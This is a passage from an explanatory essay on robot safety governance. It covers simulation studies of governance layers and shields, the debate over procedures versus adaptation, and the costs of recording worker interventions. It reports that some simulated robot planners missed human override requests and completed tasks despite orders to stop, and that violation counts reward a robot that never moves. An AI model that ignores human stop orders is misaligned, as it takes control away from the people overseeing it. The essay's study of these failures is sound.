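6. Later that morning, an engineer reads the reason and tests the vehicle with obstacles that include low pallet forks. It misses too many of them at 2.0, so the engineer rejects the value and asks the packers to tape down the loose wrap.
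7. The maintenance team tells the technician what it did and checks a week later whether the false stops have decreased.

If the engineer had approved the new value, somebody would also have had to update the list of approved settings and the risk assessment.

If the "sensitivity" setting belongs to the safety scanners, the vehicle should instead refuse the change and offer to call someone who can help. That person has to answer at 3:10 a.m., because otherwise the technician may cover a sensor.

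### Three simulation studies from 2026

Researchers have begun to test software that enforces rules like these. Three papers by one group illustrate how easily such tests can mislead.

*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring robot software on seven dimensions, including how quickly it responds to a human override and how complete its audit trail is. The paper compares four planners in 125 simulated household scenarios. In the 25 scenarios with an override, a planner with a governance layer detected and obeyed every request. A planner that writes its own code detected 56% and obeyed 40%, and the other two detected none.

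In the scenarios with forbidden actions, the governed planner scored 1 out of 1 for its audit trail and the others scored 0. This is unsurprising, because only the governed planner had a component for logging its decisions.

Some of the other scores are easy to misread. The two planners that never noticed an override had a response time of zero, the best possible score. They also completed every task in those scenarios, compared with 52% for the governed planner. Some of the overrides were orders to stop, so finishing the task could mean the robot had ignored a person. Over all the scenarios, the governed planner completed 69.6% of tasks and the others 88% to 89.6%, so a buyer who looked only at completed tasks would choose one of the planners that miss overrides.

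The study shows that success rates can hide a lack of human control. It did not test whether a person would notice a problem in time, because the software generated the override requests.

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) placed a governance layer between a simulated robot's planner and its motors. The layer blocked every risky request that lacked human approval, and without the approval step all of those requests went through. But the researchers simulated the approvals at random, so they did not test whether a busy supervisor would approve the right requests.

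The layer was much weaker once the robot was moving. It missed 38.7% of the violations that arose during an action, and detected only 24.8% of the cases in which a person came too close. This was mainly because it ignored people's proximity unless the robot shared the simulated workplace with them. A company that labelled its workplace wrongly would lose that protection.

*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a "shield" that checks each action of a simulated robot arm before the arm performs it. On five of six tasks, the shield removed 98% to 100% of the safety violations, but the robot did not complete any task. The developers had placed a forbidden zone across the middle of the workspace, and the shield cancelled the robot's whole movement on 75% to 100% of steps. In the original evaluation, a programming error also made the shield check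 the wrong position, but correcting the error did not help.

Even without the shield, the robot succeeded at only the sixth task, and only 2% of the time, so the experiment cannot measure how much useful work a shield prevents. It does show that counting violations is a bad test by itself, since a robot that never moves gets a perfect score. The researchers reached the same conclusion about their own test.

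They also tested a stricter form of change control, in which a new version of a robot's skills had to perform nearly as well as the old one to replace it. This rejected all 12 versions that the researchers had deliberately damaged, but the damage was large enough to make that almost certain. It also rejected 22.5% of the undamaged versions. Some of those may have been worse, but a check that often rejects good changes gives staff a reason to bypass it.

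### Procedures and adaptation

Safety specialists disagree about what a company should do when its records show that workers departed from procedure. One side sees these departures as hazards to remove. Regina Elsea's death at Ajin is strong evidence for this view, because a single lock on the gate would have kept the robot from moving. Workers had skipped the lock many times without being hurt, so they could not tell from experience how dangerous skipping it was.

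Surgical checklists offer a larger test. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% at eight hospitals that introduced a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) reports no significant change after hospitals throughout the province had to adopt checklists. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, although hospitals said they used the checklists in nearly all operations. One possible explanation is that some teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Both studies compared periods before and after the change, so other improvements may also have affected the results.

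The other side, often called resilience engineering, sees adaptation as a source of safety. In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), Hollnagel argues that work usually goes well because people adjust to conditions the procedures do not cover. A company that studies only failures will overlook these adjustments.

Piper Alpha also supports this view. The emergency procedure was to gather in the accommodation block, where about 80 people died. Many survivors had ignored the procedure and climbed down or jumped into the sea. There is some evidence from robots too. In Jiang and colleagues' simulated tunnels, the robot explored more with help from experienced supervisors than it did alone. But such examples are easier to recognise once the outcome is known, and people who adapt badly may not survive to describe what they did.

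The better rule probably depends on what the person can see and how long the change lasts. A worker who stops a vehicle to protect a colleague can see the danger, and the effect ends when the vehicle restarts, so it makes sense to leave people free to do this. It also makes sense to require a test before a threshold change becomes permanent, because the technician who makes it cannot see the obstacles that the vehicle will miss next month. Skipping a lock has a brief effect, but the worker cannot see whether the robot is about to start.

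Both sides need records, since nobody can correct or learn from a departure they don't know about.

### What recording costs

Recording can turn into surveillance of the people around the robot. The draft standard for the ethical black box has fields for sound and camera images, and the exoskeleton's recorder was designed to capture signals from the wearer's muscles. An employer could use such data to judge how tired or strong a worker is. Companies can reduce this risk by using the data only for investigations and limiting who can read them. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN working group on recorders for automated vehicles took a similar position. The group said the main purpose is to monitor safety and identify when the automated system was in control, and that liability is secondary.

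The time spent on paperwork is easier to estimate. At the original threshold, the warehouse vehicle makes 134 false stops a day. Filling in a two-minute form for each would take about four and a half hours, while a five-second tap would take 11 minutes. Staff could also give a reason for only one stop in ten, which would still show that most of the stops involve loose wrap. Storage costs money too. CLEPA, the European association of car suppliers, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that excessive data retention would raise cloud costs and complicate vehicles.

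The most dangerous effect of recording interventions could be that workers hesitate before stopping a robot. A vehicle moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 3 metres while a worker spends two seconds wondering whether they will have to explain a stop. No screen should therefore prompt for a reason until the robot has stopped. Nobody appears to have measured how much recording delays people who work with robots, but the fear of blame found in hospitals makes some delay plausible.

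Strict recording can also lead workers to use unrecorded workarounds. Nurses attached copies of patients' barcodes to doorframes, and a worker who finds the threshold menu locked can tape over a sensor. The number of logged interventions would fall while the risk rose. *Physical AI* notes that fewer interventions do not necessarily mean that a robot has improved. A company can look for signs of hidden changes, such as false stops dropping from 134 to 46 a day without any approved change, and should ask what caused the drop before praising anyone for it.

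### Does recording reduce accidents?

The nearest evidence comes from road vehicles. In *Traffic accident reduction by monitoring driver behaviour with in-car data recorders* (2000), Wouters and Bos estimated that recorders reduced accidents in commercial fleets by about 20%. Drivers who know that someone can check their driving may take more care, so the result does not show that the companies learned anything from the data. Workers whose interventions in a robot's operation are recorded might react differently, by avoiding necessary interventions.

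No comparable evaluation seems to exist for robots, and one would have to be large. Suppose 100 warehouses have a total of 20 robot injuries a year, and better recording prevents a fifth of them. The expected number falls to 16, but chance alone typically changes the yearly total by four or five. Better recording would also reveal minor injuries that staff previously didn't report, so the official count could rise even as the warehouses became safer.
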